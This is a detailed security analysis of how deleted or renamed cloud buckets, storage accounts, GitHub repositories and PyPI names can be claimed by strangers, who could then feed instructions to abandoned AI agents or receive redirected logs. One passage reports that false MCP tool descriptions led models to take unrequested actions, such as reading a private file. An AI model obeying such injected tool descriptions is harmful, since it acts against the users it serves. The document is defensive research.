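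The condition protects only the clients that use it, and anyone can still claim the bucket name. AWS therefore overstated its effect when, in reply to watchTowr's findings, it described the condition as designed to prevent unintended reuse of bucket names. Someone who clicks an old link does not send an account number, and neither does a script that simply downloads a file from a web address. Parad points out that customers who rely on somebody else's library can't assume that it uses the condition. Harris did not think the condition was relevant to the cases watchTowr had found, many of which involved software and documents that other people already had. An abandoned agent is protected only if somebody added the account number while the agent still had an operator.

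### When the account closes or nobody pays

When an operator vanishes, AWS probably suspends its account for nonpayment. The operator is unlikely to delete its buckets one by one first. If nobody pays within 30 days of suspension, AWS closes the account. After another 60 days, the closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the contents.

A customer can also close an account deliberately. The customer can reopen it during a 90-day post-closure period, after which AWS deletes the content and nearly all other resources. The two guides differ on the time between closure and permanent closure, with one giving 60 days and the other 90. An unpaid account might therefore last 90 or 120 days from suspension. These periods can change. An older AWS page, *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access*, gave 90 days before closure and put termination at 150 days.

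AWS keeps a suspended account's data, but requests from the account fail, according to an answer in the forum thread *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*. The account's bucket names seem to stay reserved until the closure is permanent. In *Cannot re-create S3 bucket present in a deleted account*, a customer closed an account without first deleting a bucket, then tried to recreate it from a new account about a month later. S3 reported that the name was unavailable and that all access to the old bucket was disabled. According to the accepted answer, AWS holds the name for 90 days in case the customer reopens the account. This is plausible because reopening an account restores its content, but the answer came from a forum user, and another reply suggested that the wait could be much longer.

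AWS's documentation does not specify what happens to a global bucket name after an account is permanently closed. The closure guide covers content and resources but does not mention bucket names. AWS does confirm, in its guidance on the logging service CloudTrail, that it permanently deletes the buckets that hold a closed account's logs. Deleting a bucket normally releases its name, so a stranger can probably claim the name soon afterwards. But an operator cannot rely on the name being released by a certain date or protected permanently.

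After an AWS account is permanently closed, no later customer can create buckets with its account regional names, because AWS never reuses the account's number. An agent that still looks for such a bucket will get errors for as long as it runs.

The next table applies these rules to the firm's agent, which somebody switches off on day 200. It assumes that AWS releases a global name as soon as a closure becomes permanent.

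| What happens on day 0 | Release of the name | Capture window |
|---|---|---|
| The firm deletes the bucket | Usually day 0 to 3 | 197 to 200 days |
| The firm closes its account but leaves the bucket in place | Day 90 | 110 days |
| AWS suspends the account for non-payment | Day 90 or 120 | 110 or 80 days |
| Any of these, with an account regional name | Never | None |

A firm that deletes its buckets before closing its account therefore exposes its agent about three months earlier than one that just closes the account. AWS tells customers that they do not need to delete resources first. Leaving the bucket in place is also safer when something may still use its global name.

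These windows apply to agents that run outside the closed account, for example on an office computer or with another cloud provider. If the firm's agent ran on a server in the same AWS account, closing the account should have stopped it well before the bucket name became available.

A firm that closes its AWS account can also lose any domain it registered through Route 53, an AWS service. After the account closes, AWS sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the domain. Depending on the registrar, AWS either deletes the domain within 30 days or releases it to the registrar. This can happen years before the registration was due to expire. If the account's main email address is at the same domain, the suspension cuts off the email the firm needs to recover the account, and the firm cannot reinstate the domain without the account.

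## Deleted resource names on Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud both require storage names to be unique among all their customers, much as Amazon does for ordinary buckets. After a deletion, Google usually releases a bucket's name within seconds, while Azure reserves many names for the organisation that last used them. How long Azure reserves them is unclear, because Microsoft's staff have given figures between 7 and 180 days and its documentation mostly gives none.

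### Recovering a deleted storage account

Azure customers keep their files in storage accounts. An account's name is part of its web address, so an account called "firmfiles" would have the address firmfiles.blob.core.windows.net. Each account belongs to a subscription, through which the customer pays for resources. Each subscription belongs to a tenant, which is an organisation's directory of users and can have several subscriptions.

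A customer can sometimes recover a deleted storage account within 14 days, according to Microsoft's *Recover a deleted storage account*. This works only for accounts created with Azure's current deployment system, and only if nobody has since created an account with the same name. Microsoft does not guarantee recovery. A customer that encrypted the account with its own key and later deleted the vault that held the key must restore the vault first.

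The 14-day grace period applies to the account and its data, and the name may still be available during that time. Azure would hardly need the condition about a new account if it refused the name to everyone for those 14 days. A separate mechanism, name reservation, determines who can use a deleted name and when.

### How long Azure reserves a name

Microsoft explains the reservation in *Prevent dangling DNS entries and avoid subdomain takeover*. If a company deletes a resource but leaves a "dangling" DNS record that points to the resource's Azure address, whoever next obtains that address receives the traffic for the company's subdomain and can get a valid certificate for it. The reservation gives the company time to remove the record or reclaim the name. Only subscriptions in the former tenant can use the name until the reservation expires, after which any subscription can.

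The guide's example is a classic cloud service, an older way of running applications on Azure. Subscriptions A and B belong to the same tenant, and A deletes a service with the address test.cloudapp.net. Either subscription can recreate it immediately, but other customers must wait for a period the guide does not specify. The guide also lists storage account addresses among those that can be left dangling, but it describes no reservation for them.

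Moderators on Microsoft's support forum have given two incompatible answers about when a deleted storage account's name can be reused. Russell (2023), in *Storage account/API management deletion issue*, asked why a name was still unavailable 17 days after the account was deleted. A Microsoft moderator replied that the 14-day recovery period was a separate matter, and that Azure ties the name to the customer's subscription for 180 days if it is an enterprise subscription, and otherwise usually for 7 days, sometimes 30. When Kawamura (2026) described a similar problem in *help getting storage account created/restored*, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff answered that nobody can use the name for 14 days, after which any Azure customer can.

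Microsoft's documentation does not settle the conflict, but users' reports count against a fixed period of 14 days. Kawamura's account name was still unavailable after 14 days, and Samuel, in *Storage Account Name Taken*, reported that two names were unavailable about a month after deletion. Other customers could have claimed these three names, but a longer reservation would also explain why they were unavailable. Kawamura's case is weaker evidence because the forum identifies him or her as a Microsoft employee, and the company's own subscriptions may follow different rules. In *Purge delete items in Azure Subscription*, a moderator told Alvarez Clayton (2023) that a web app's name would become available after the cooling-off period unless an internal subscription had used it.

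Unit 42 tested the hold on storage names by deleting storage accounts and trying to create them again, and published the results in *The Global Namespace Risk* in June 2026. If soft delete, which keeps deleted data recoverable, was turned off on the original account, another subscription in the same tenant could reuse the name promptly. Other tenants had to wait "several days". These results match the tenant-based reservation in Microsoft's guide, but they do not show whether the wait is 7 days or 180.

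The difference matters a great deal for the firm's agent, which somebody switches off on day 200. If the agent fetches its instructions from a storage account that the firm deletes on day 0, the capture window depends on the reservation:

| Reservation | Capture window |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 193 days |
| 14 days | 186 days |
| 30 days | 170 days |
| 180 days | 20 days |

A small firm may not have an enterprise subscription, so it should not count on the longest period.

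### Periods for other Azure services

In November 2022, Microsoft (2022) announced a reservation for deleted names on App Service, which runs websites and web applications. The reservation applies by default to addresses ending in azurewebsites.net. Microsoft says only that the former tenant gets "some time", and the moderator who answered Alvarez Clayton called the period "lengthy". Microsoft uses the same arrangement for Container Registry, where customers store packaged software, and again gives no number of days.

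App Configuration stores settings that applications load while they run, so an operator could plausibly use it to control an agent. According to Microsoft's *Soft delete*, Microsoft reserves the name of a deleted store for a retention period unless the owner purges the store, which deletes it permanently. The owner chooses the period in days when creating the store and cannot change it later. The owner can prevent an early purge by turning on purge protection, which nobody can turn off. Stores in the free tier have no soft delete.

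The recovery period for a deleted resource does not reliably indicate when its name will be released. Microsoft keeps a deleted instance of API Management, a service that controls access to other programs, for 48 hours, and nobody can reuse its name during that time. Russell deleted and purged an instance, but its name was still unavailable 17 days later. The moderator attributed this to the same reservation that was blocking the storage account.

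| Service | Hold on the name after deletion | Who can reuse it during the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Storage accounts | Not documented; staff have given 7, 14, 30 and 180 days | The former tenant, in Unit 42's test |
| App Service | Length not documented | The former tenant |
| Container Registry | Length not documented | The former tenant |
| App Configuration, standard and premium tiers | The retention period, unless the owner purges the store | Nobody |
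| App Configuration, free tier | None documented | Not applicable |
| API Management | 48 hours for recovery; staff describe a further reservation | Nobody during the 48 hours |
| Classic cloud services | Length not documented | The former tenant |

Because Microsoft does not publish the periods, an operator who is shutting down cannot work out how long its old addresses will stay safe. Microsoft may have reasons for this, such as making it harder for squatters to plan.

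### Host names with an added hash

Microsoft also offers some addresses that do not depend on a waiting period. In Microsoft's *Public preview* (2024), the company introduced an option for the DNS names of public IP addresses. It inserts a hash, here a string tied to the owner's part of Azure, between the name the customer chooses and the location:

`files.hash.eastus.cloudapp.azure.com`

The customer decides whether the hash stays the same across a tenant, a subscription or a resource group (a set of resources the customer manages together). Within that scope, the customer can delete the address and later recreate it. A stranger elsewhere on Azure who chooses the name "files" gets a different hash and therefore a different address, so references to the old address will fail instead of leading to the stranger's resource.

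App Service has a similar option. *Secure Unique Default Hostnames* (YutangLin, 2024) announced that it was generally available for web apps and in preview for Functions, a service that runs small programs on demand. Customers can choose it only when they create an app, so existing apps keep their old addresses, as existing buckets do on Amazon's cloud. Neither of Microsoft's hashed options covers storage accounts.

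Other protections apply to the DNS record that points to the resource. An alias record in Azure DNS becomes empty when the owner deletes the resource, so it stops pointing to the name before a stranger can claim it. This works for public IP addresses and three of Azure's services for directing or delivering web traffic, but not for storage accounts or App Service. An App Service customer can add a verification record to its domain to prevent other subscriptions from attaching that domain to their apps.

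Microsoft's dangling DNS guide and App Service guide agree that the verification record protects traffic to the customer's own domain. The App Service guide says the record also stops a stranger from creating an app with the old Azure name, but the dangling DNS guide says it does not. An agent that uses the azurewebsites.net address directly should therefore not rely on the record. Alias and verification records protect the firm only while it keeps its domain. In the earlier example, a stranger could register that domain on day 54.

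### Google Cloud Storage buckets

Anyone can reuse the name of a deleted Google bucket, typically within seconds, according to Google Cloud's *About Cloud Storage buckets*. If the customer deletes the whole project, the unit in which Google groups a customer's resources, Google may not release the bucket's name for weeks or longer. As on Amazon's cloud, an operator who first deletes each bucket separately may expose an agent sooner than one who closes everything at once.

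Google also has a soft-delete feature for recovering a deleted bucket, but it does not reserve the bucket's name. If somebody else takes the name during the recovery period, the former holder can no longer restore the bucket. This cannot happen with a deleted store in the paid tiers of Azure App Configuration.

*How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* (Amir and Mulugeta, September 2025) sets out Google's advice for customers. It cites watchTowr's experiment with abandoned Amazon buckets as evidence of the scale of the problem. Amir and Mulugeta recommend naming buckets that hold critical data after a domain and adding random characters to the names of others. When a bucket is no longer needed, they advise customers to remove every reference to it, including those in public documents and clients' systems. If that is not possible, customers should empty the bucket and keep it. They also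 recommend maintaining a list of deleted buckets.

Random characters make a company's future bucket names hard to guess, but they do not protect a name that already appears in a public script or an old link. Keeping the empty bucket, as AWS also recommends, works better, but somebody must keep the project open. Removing references and maintaining a list also require an operator, so both must be done before the shutdown.

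A domain-based name offers some protection even after the operator has gone. Only a verified owner of example.com, or someone the owner authorises, can create a bucket called files.example.com. If the firm deletes such a bucket on day 0, a stranger cannot claim the name until the domain is also available. The relevant release date is the later of the two:

r = max(release of the bucket name, release of the domain)

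With the domain available on day 54, the capture window would be about 146 days instead of 200. A stranger who registered the domain could presumably pass Google's ownership check and create the bucket. The operator could delay this by renewing the domain for several years before closing.

### Services that kept sending data

Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, mainly studied what happens to automatic data streams when their destination is deleted. Cloud customers often set up a service to copy its logs or files into a bucket, then rarely check it again. Unit 42 found that several such services identified the bucket only by name, so if someone else later created a bucket with that name, the service resumed sending data to the new bucket.

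The tests covered a selection of services at each provider. At Google, these were Cloud Logging, which exports activity records; Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs; and Storage Transfer Service, which moves files in bulk. At Amazon, they were S3 replication, which copies each new file to a second bucket, and Data Firehose, which delivers streams of data. All five sent data to a bucket in an outside account or project.

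Azure Monitor also sent logs to a re-created storage account, but the researchers could show this only between subscriptions in the same tenant, because the name reservation kept other tenants out. Azure Monitor's settings recorded the destination's full resource identifier, but the service delivered logs using the account's web address, which contained only the name and was therefore less exact.

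Most of Unit 42's scenarios begin with an intruder who has permission to delete the original bucket. That permission gave more power than intended, because people with a common storage role could redirect logs without permission to change the log settings. The scenario more relevant to abandoned names is one where the customer deletes the bucket but forgets the service that writes to it. Anyone who knows the name can then claim it. Unit 42's study describes this case but does not demonstrate it.

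The researchers had not found anyone using the technique in a real attack. They warn that it would be hard to detect because the settings still look correct and customers may seldom open a bucket used only for backups. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

The providers responded differently:

| Provider | Services that kept sending data | Change reported |
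|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud Logging | The service now checks which project holds the bucket |
| Google | Pub/Sub and Storage Transfer Service | No specific repair announced |
| Amazon | S3 replication and Data Firehose | None to these services |
| Microsoft | Azure Monitor, within one tenant | None; Microsoft referred customers to its advice on dangling DNS |

Google Cloud published its security bulletin on 22 June 2026 and rated the flaw medium severity. Cloud Logging now checks, each time it writes, that the bucket still belongs to the project that owned it when the customer set up the export. If it doesn't, the export fails. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot routing and storing logs*, the service marks the export as misconfigured and emails the customer's technical contacts, or the project's owners if there are none. The customer can resume the export by setting it up again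 or moving the bucket back.

An honest customer who moves a bucket between projects will also trigger this error, but this is a minor inconvenience. The check runs automatically, so it keeps the firm's logs from reaching the stranger even if the firm has closed and nobody reads the emails.

It is less clear whether Google fixed Pub/Sub and Storage Transfer Service. Unit 42 reports in general terms that Google changed how such services interact with storage, but the bulletin covers only Cloud Logging. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting Cloud Storage subscriptions* lists errors for a Pub/Sub destination that is missing or that Pub/Sub lacks permission to use, but none for a bucket that has moved to another project. Without a clear statement from Google, customers should not assume that either service makes the new check.

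Unit 42 recommends that Amazon and Google customers protect themselves by preventing their services from sending data outside the organisation, though it notes that Amazon's version of this restriction has limitations. It also recommends letting very few people delete buckets and using Amazon's account regional namespaces for new buckets.

### A delay for every reference, or a repair to one service

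Azure's reservation applies to the name, so it protects every reference to that name, including old links, forgotten scripts and abandoned agents, even if whoever wrote them never thought about the risk. All of these references lose that protection when the reservation ends.

Google's fix protects only references from Cloud Logging, which will reject a stranger's bucket that reuses a deleted bucket's name, no matter how long ago the original was deleted. Anyone can still claim the name, so a program that downloads a file from the same address is not protected.

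Suppose the firm's agent downloads its instructions from a Google bucket to which Cloud Logging also exports the firm's logs. The firm deletes the bucket on day 0 but leaves the export running. A stranger could supply instructions to the agent for almost 200 days but would never receive the exported logs. On Azure, with a 30-day reservation and Azure Monitor handling the logs, neither the agent nor the logs would be exposed to another tenant for the first 30 days. The agent would then be exposed for 170 days. The logs probably would be too, although Unit 42 did not test Azure Monitor after a reservation had ended.

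The delay also affects honest customers. Russell wanted to move a storage account to another subscription and keep its name, but had to use a different name while waiting. An ownership check leaves names available, but the provider has to add it to each service. In several products, Google has had to fix a related flaw that let an attacker predict a bucket's name and claim it before the customer's first use. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in Agentspace. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) describes it in Vertex AI Experiments, where an attacker could steal or tamper with AI models. In August, Lutra Security's *Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Search for Commerce* (2026) described a third case, which Google had fixed in April.

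Amazon's bucket owner condition is a more general form of the same check because it can protect an agent's downloads as well as a log export, but the operator has to set it up before leaving. Azure's reservation needs no setup, though only some services have one. A provider could use both methods by holding a deleted name for some months and making its own services check who owns the destination.

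## Renamed and deleted GitHub accounts

GitHub holds the usernames of deleted accounts for 90 days and permanently retires the names of heavily used repositories. Neither rule protects a lightly used repository whose owner only changes username, so a stranger can claim its old address while software still uses it.

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Its address combines the owner's username with the repository's name, so the firm in the earlier example might keep its agent's instructions at `firm/agent-files`. Suppose the agent clones this repository (downloads a complete copy) once a day. A stranger who obtained the username `firm` could create another repository called `agent-files`, and the agent would clone that one instead.

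### Renaming an account and deleting it

The 90-day hold in GitHub's *Personal account reference* applies only to deletion, and *Username changes* mentions no waiting period after a rename. A rename therefore gives people who use the old address no time to react, though it may seem less risky than a deletion because the account holder is still around.

Users of a repository may not know that its address has changed, because GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, much as Hugging Face does for renamed AI models. The redirect works for both uploads and downloads. It continues after someone else registers the old username, until they also create a repository with the old name. *Supply Chain Insecurity* tested this by creating and renaming an account, then taking over the old address, which permanently disabled the redirect.

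GitHub advises anyone who renames an account to update the addresses in existing copies of their repositories, but owners can do this only on their own machines. A few links fail immediately, including those to the old profile page and to gists (short files shared outside a repository). If the firm had kept its instructions in a gist, a rename would have stopped the agent's downloads the same day.

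The table shows what happens to an agent that somebody switches off on day 200, assuming that GitHub has not retired the repository's name.

| What the firm does on day 0 | What the agent receives at first | Release | Capture window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the account and its username | The firm's files | Never | None |
| Renames the account | The firm's files, through a redirect | Day 0 | 200 days |
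| Deletes the account | An error | Day 90 | 110 days |
| Moves the repository to another account and deletes the old one | The firm's files, through a redirect | Day 90 | 110 days |

The last case can follow a merger, when the buyer moves the projects to its own account and closes the old one. A firm that only wants to stop publishing can delete the repository and keep the account. The agent will then get errors, and no other account can use the address.

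### Which names GitHub retires

In April 2018, GitHub announced in *New tools for open source maintainers* that it would retire the name of any open-source project with more than 100 clones in the week before its owner's account was renamed or deleted. GitHub retires only the combination of username and repository name, so someone else can still register the username and create repositories with other names under it.

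GitHub has since added more criteria. Some concern GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as testing or publishing software. These jobs often use components, called actions, from other people's repositories, and GitHub lists many of them in its Marketplace. Another criterion covers container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. GitHub's *Username reference* gives the current rules for a rename, and the same thresholds apply to a deletion:

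| What the account holds | When GitHub retires the name | Period that counts |
|---|---|---|
| A public repository | More than 100 clones | The week before the change |
| A public repository | More than 100 uses of GitHub Actions | The week before the change |
| A public repository with an action listed on Marketplace | Always | Not applicable |
| A public container image | More than 5,000 downloads | None given |

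An agent that clones a repository once a day makes 7 clones a week. If n agents each clone it c times a day, and nobody else does, the repository passes the threshold when

7 × c × n > 100

If each agent clones the repository once a day, it takes 15 agents to reach the threshold that protects the name, since 14 make 98 clones a week and 15 make 105. If they clone every four hours, 3 agents are enough. A single agent that clones every hour makes 168 clones a week and passes the threshold by itself. A project used only by a few abandoned agents that clone once a day is therefore unprotected, no matter how much harm a stranger could do through them.

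These figures depend on GitHub counting every clone, but GitHub does not publish its counting method. Its guides do not specify whether repeated clones from one machine count separately, or whether an agent updating an existing copy counts as a clone. An operator therefore can't be sure that a repository near the threshold qualifies. Listing an action on Marketplace is a more certain way to qualify, because that criterion has no minimum level of use.

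The protection also depends on how many clones a repository gets around the week of the change, so one that thousands of people cloned every week for years loses it if use has fallen to 90 clones by then. Aqua's *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking* points out that projects that became popular only after a rename are also unprotected at their old addresses. An agent that outlives its operator is likely to depend on a project whose use is declining.

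### How many old addresses are open

In the same study, published in 2023, Aqua Security tried to estimate how many repositories strangers could take over. It compiled 125 million repository names from the June 2019 logs of GHTorrent, a project that recorded public activity on GitHub, and checked a sample of 1%, or 1.25 million names. It counted a repository as vulnerable if its address redirected to another one and nobody held the old username. It found 36,983 vulnerable repositories, or 2.95% of the sample.

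Aqua concluded that millions of GitHub's 300 million or more repositories might be vulnerable, but this is a rough guess. The sampled names were about four years old, so their owners had had longer to rename their accounts than owners of newer repositories. Aqua also did not check whether GitHub had retired the names, reasoning that researchers had repeatedly found ways around the retirement rule. Some of the 36,983 names were therefore probably protected. However, the count excludes deleted accounts that left no redirect.

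The study also found such references in projects from Lyft and Google. A Lyft installation script downloaded and ran a file from the YesGraph account, whose name was available to register. Users following the instructions in one of Google's repositories would clone a project from the account of Socratic, which Google had bought in 2018. The instructions still worked because of the redirect, but anyone could have registered Socratic's old username. Lyft said that its repository was no longer in use and deprecated it within two days, and Google corrected its instructions.

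*Supply Chain Insecurity*, from January 2026, tested whether GitHub had retired old repository names. It examined 83,632 GitHub repositories listed in CocoaPods, a directory of components for iPhone apps, and found 5,056 (6%) at abandoned addresses. The researchers then registered the available usernames of the more popular ones and typed the old repository names into GitHub's form for creating a repository. The form shows whether a name is retired before it is submitted, so they could check each name without breaking the redirect.

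They checked 236 addresses that redirected to repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and could have taken over 186 of them (79%). Of the repositories they classed as vulnerable, 42 had more than 1,000 stars. The researchers had expected GitHub's 5,000-download threshold to protect these, but GitHub applies that threshold to container images, not repositories. The stars belong to the projects at their new addresses, so some projects may have become popular after the rename. Even so, retirement often fails to protect the old addresses of projects that are popular now.

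In a sample of 9,212 iPhone apps, 80 used a component from one of the abandoned addresses. They included two fitness apps and an antivirus app whose Android versions each had more than 100 million installations.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* looked for the same weakness in tools for AI agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools, and several independent websites list the servers. In mid-2025 the researchers collected 52,539 listings from four of these sites, and more than 99% pointed to public GitHub repositories. For 212 listings, the repository was gone and its owner's username appeared to be available. Another 304 listings still worked, but only through a redirect from a username that appeared to be available.

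Together these make up about 1% of the listings. The number that a stranger could capture may be lower, because the researchers checked only whether each account existed. A recently deleted account might still have been within its 90 days, and GitHub might have retired some of the repository names. For 139 of the redirected servers, the developer had also submitted a new listing under the current username. The directory offered both listings, and a user who picked the older one would depend on an address the developer no longer controlled.

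A stranger who took over one of these repositories could change the tool's description as well as its code. The description is part of the input the AI model uses to choose its actions. In the same study's tests, false descriptions led models from three companies to take actions the user had not requested, such as reading a private file.

### Ways round the retirement rule

Retiring a name works only if GitHub blocks every way a repository can acquire it. GitHub stopped people from directly creating a repository with a retired name, but researchers found combinations of account and repository changes that could still give a repository that name. Checkmarx's *Attacking the Software Supply Chain with a Simple Rename* describes two such flaws and how long GitHub took to fix them.

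Checkmarx reported one flaw in November 2021. GitHub announced a repair in March 2022, but in May Checkmarx found the method still worked. Later that month an attacker used it or something similar against open-source projects, and GitHub repaired the flaw shortly afterwards. In June 2022 Checkmarx reported another flaw, which GitHub rated as high severity and repaired in September. More than 10,000 Go, Swift and PHP packages depended on renamed accounts and would have been at risk.

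An independent researcher, Joren Vrancken, found another method in 2022. Checkmarx then found a fourth, described in its *Persistent Threat*, which exploited the timing of two nearly simultaneous changes. Checkmarx reported the flaw on 1 March 2023, and GitHub confirmed on 1 September that it had fixed it. This time Checkmarx counted more than 4,000 packages at risk, hundreds of them with over 1,000 stars.

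These figures are for packages that an attacker could have taken over. Most were probably never attacked, but the figures show how much software relied on this one check. Checkmarx also notes that GitHub gives users no sign of whether a name is protected. Only someone who holds the username can find out through the form used in the CocoaPods study, and that person may be the attacker.

### GitHub's defence of the threshold

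In *Repo-jacking explained* (2024), Kevin Backhouse, a researcher at GitHub's Security Lab, defended the threshold for retiring names. "Repo-jacking" is a common term for capturing a repository's old address. Backhouse argued that retirement can inconvenience users, so GitHub should use it only when security requires it. He also argued that an attack is unlikely to affect many people, because an attacker can target only projects below the threshold. In addition, most software reaches its users through package managers such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI, which do not accept a new version from someone who has merely captured the repository.

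Retiring a repository name causes little inconvenience. Someone who renames an account and later returns to the old username can't recreate the retired repository there, and a newcomer who takes the username can't use that repository name. The username itself stays available, whereas retiring a domain would remove the whole name from use. Because the inconvenience is small, the case for limiting retirement to busy projects is weaker.

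The argument about reach depends on whether the number of clones reflects how many people a project affects. In May 2022, someone Backhouse describes as a security researcher took over the repository `hautelook/phpass`. Packagist, the main directory of PHP packages, automatically collected new releases from GitHub, so it distributed the malicious version without requiring the maintainer's password. Backhouse treats this as an exception and reports that Packagist has since removed the risk.

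Checkmarx's 2022 account appears to describe the same attack. Checkmarx attributes the capture of popular PHP packages, with millions of downloads, to a flaw in GitHub's retirement check. If that is right, GitHub failed to enforce its rule in the phpass case, which makes the case weaker evidence that the threshold was too high. The case still shows that package managers are not a dependable second barrier, because Packagist distributed the malicious version.

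A flaw in npm, which GitHub owns, is stronger evidence against the threshold. The security company Bloom found it in a feature called Trusted Publishing, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). The feature let a maintainer name a GitHub repository that could publish new versions of a package. When that repository ran its publishing job, GitHub issued a signed token, which npm exchanged for temporary permission to publish.

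The token contained permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner. Backhouse had cited the repository's number as a protection against capture and listed npm among the services that used these tokens. But npm checked only the name, so anyone who captured an old repository address and set up a matching job could publish to the package. Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on a package of its own.

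Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, counting only those whose repository names a stranger could still claim. GitHub's thresholds had therefore protected none of them. Together the packages had more than a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. Most were small, as Backhouse's argument would predict, but an attacker could claim the repository names of many packages at once. A package can also have many users while its repository has few clones, because npm downloads do not pass through the GitHub repository.

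AI agents may expose more people and machines to such packages. Bloom estimates from monitoring data on dozens of organisations that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and almost 350 on a software developer's, not counting dependencies.

GitHub announced a fix on 2 October 2026. An unused publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful publication ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. According to Zorz, GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older arrangements to their original repositories. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw before the fix.

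### Pinning a commit or checking the repository's ID

Developers can protect software that downloads directly from GitHub by pinning a commit, a saved version of a repository identified by a hash. Backhouse notes that an attacker could in theory pass off other content under the same ID, but this is very unlikely because it would require breaking SHA-1, the hash function that produces the IDs.

A version number does not give the same protection as a commit ID, because whoever holds the repository can attach the number to different content. A GitHub Actions job, for example, can request an action by version number, such as `v1.0.1`, or by a 40-character commit ID. A stranger who claims the repository's old name can reuse `v1.0.1` for different content.

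Some package tools only partly pin their components. *Supply Chain Insecurity* found that CocoaPods records a checksum of the file that describes a component, but not of the component's code. Apple's Swift Package Manager records commit IDs but can replace them at the next build if somebody has moved the version label. Developers can specify commits themselves, but only 33 of the 5,137 CocoaPods components at abandoned addresses specified one in every version.

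Checking the repository's ID is more practical than pinning for an agent whose instructions change. GitHub gives each repository a unique ID number that stays the same when the owner renames the repository, and a stranger's replacement gets a different number. The firm can record the number while it still controls the repository. Before each download, the agent looks up the number of the repository at that address and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one.

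Like Amazon's bucket owner condition, this check lets the original holder update the files but rejects files from a stranger. Backhouse's sample program also stops if the repository's name has changed, which would alert an operator to a rename while the redirect still worked. An abandoned agent would stop running, even if its instructions still came from the right repository.

A repository keeps its number when it is transferred to another account, so checking that number will not detect a legitimate transfer to a new owner. A program can detect the transfer by also checking the owner's permanent number. As with Amazon's condition, the operator has to set up these checks before leaving, and they do not stop an intruder who gets into the original account.

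### Keeping a username without using it

A stranger can't obtain the username of a firm that disappeared without closing its account, unless they have a valid trademark complaint. GitHub notes that some activity isn't publicly visible, so an account that looks abandoned may still be in use. It also prohibits buying and selling usernames. An abandoned agent is therefore safer than it would be under the 90-day hold, unless GitHub removes or renames the account for squatting.

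One of the simplest defences for an organisation that changes its username is to register the old one again as a placeholder, as Aqua advises, so that nobody else can create repositories there. This protects every repository, including those below the retirement threshold, but it may conflict with GitHub's ban on squatting because a placeholder account is inactive by design. The account protects existing links rather than saving a name for later, but GitHub's policy contains no explicit exception for this. The organisation therefore depends on GitHub tolerating the placeholder, and somebody has to keep control of the account for as long as the old references remain in use.

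## Abandoned and deleted projects on the Python Package Index

The Python Package Index (PyPI) sometimes gives an abandoned project to a new owner. The process is slow, and people decide each case. If the owner deletes the project instead, anyone can usually claim its name at once.

All PyPI projects share one pool of names. Suppose the firm in the earlier example had published its agent's tools as a package called `firm-tools`, and the agent installed the latest version every day. Installing a Python package can run its publisher's code, so whoever controlled that name could run programs on the agent's machine.

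### How PyPI reassigns an abandoned name

Langa (2017) proposed PyPI's first written policy for disputed names in *PEP 541*. (A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, proposes a change to Python or to how its community works.) Langa argued that decisions made without guidelines could look arbitrary to users and were stressful for the people making them. In March 2018 a working group of the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, voted to adopt the policy. Announcing the vote in *PEP 541*, van Rossum (2018) recalled that mypy, a tool for checking Python code, had regained its name this way from an inactive project whose owner did not answer email.

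PyPI treats a project as abandoned only if all three of these conditions hold:

- PyPI's administrators cannot reach the owner. They must try at least three times, using the email address in the owner's profile, the author's address listed for the project, and any addresses in its documentation or on its home page. They stop trying after six weeks.
- The project has had no release in the past twelve months.
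- The owner has shown no activity on the project's home page, or the project has no home page.

PyPI doesn't remove a project just because its owner has abandoned it. Somebody has to ask for the name, and the conditions depend on what that person plans to do with it. PyPI's *Name Retention*, the current policy page, keeps the rules from the original proposal:

| Condition | To continue the project | To reuse the name for another project |
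|---|---|---|
| The applicant has tried and failed to contact the owner | Required | Required |
| The applicant can explain why a different name would not do | Required | Required |
| Work the applicant must already have done | Improvements to a separate copy of the project | A notable project that already exists |
| Downloads indicate that nobody uses the old package | Not required | Required |
| The administrators have no other reservations | Required | Required |

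The administrators never reassign a name against the wishes of an owner they can reach, and they do not settle disputes over active projects. However, the working group can reassign a name even when a request does not meet every condition, and the foundation can transfer a project over a trademark or copyright infringement claim.

These rules make a quick capture very difficult. Let x be the number of days between the project's last release and day 0, when the firm disappears. If the administrators use the full six weeks to look for the owner, the earliest date for a transfer is day

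r = max(0, 365 − x) + 42

If the firm published a release on the day it closed, r is day 407, long after somebody switches the agent off on day 200. The twelve months run from the last release, so if that release was already a year old when the firm closed, a transfer could take place on day 42, leaving a window of 158 days. This rule therefore gives less protection to a stable package that rarely needs updates than to one that changes every month.

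Even then, a stranger would have to file a public request and support it with a record of real work. An attacker prepared to do that work would probably ask to continue the project, because that request has no download test. The test would make no sense there, since a project with many users most needs a new maintainer. The written conditions do not include a check of the applicant's identity or history, so the protection depends on whether the administrators have reservations about the request.

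A staff shortage used to delay requests further. Maria (2026), in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, reports that the queue of name requests was 16 months behind before she became PyPI's first support specialist in July 2024. PyPI's review of the year (PyPI, 2025) puts the backlog at nine months, possibly because it refers to a later date. PyPI handled more than 500 requests in 2025 and had cleared the backlog by December. Applicants now wait about a week for a first response, but a decision can take much longer, particularly when the administrators have to look for the owner. Clearing the backlog helped honest volunteers, but it also ended a delay that had incidentally protected old references.

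### Old versions and the meaning of "in use"

After a transfer, the project's old files remain available unless the new owner deletes them, according to a reply in the forum thread *The fate of artifacts after a PEP 541 transfer?*. So an agent will usually keep getting the former owner's files if it asks for an exact version, but will get the new owner's if it asks for the latest.

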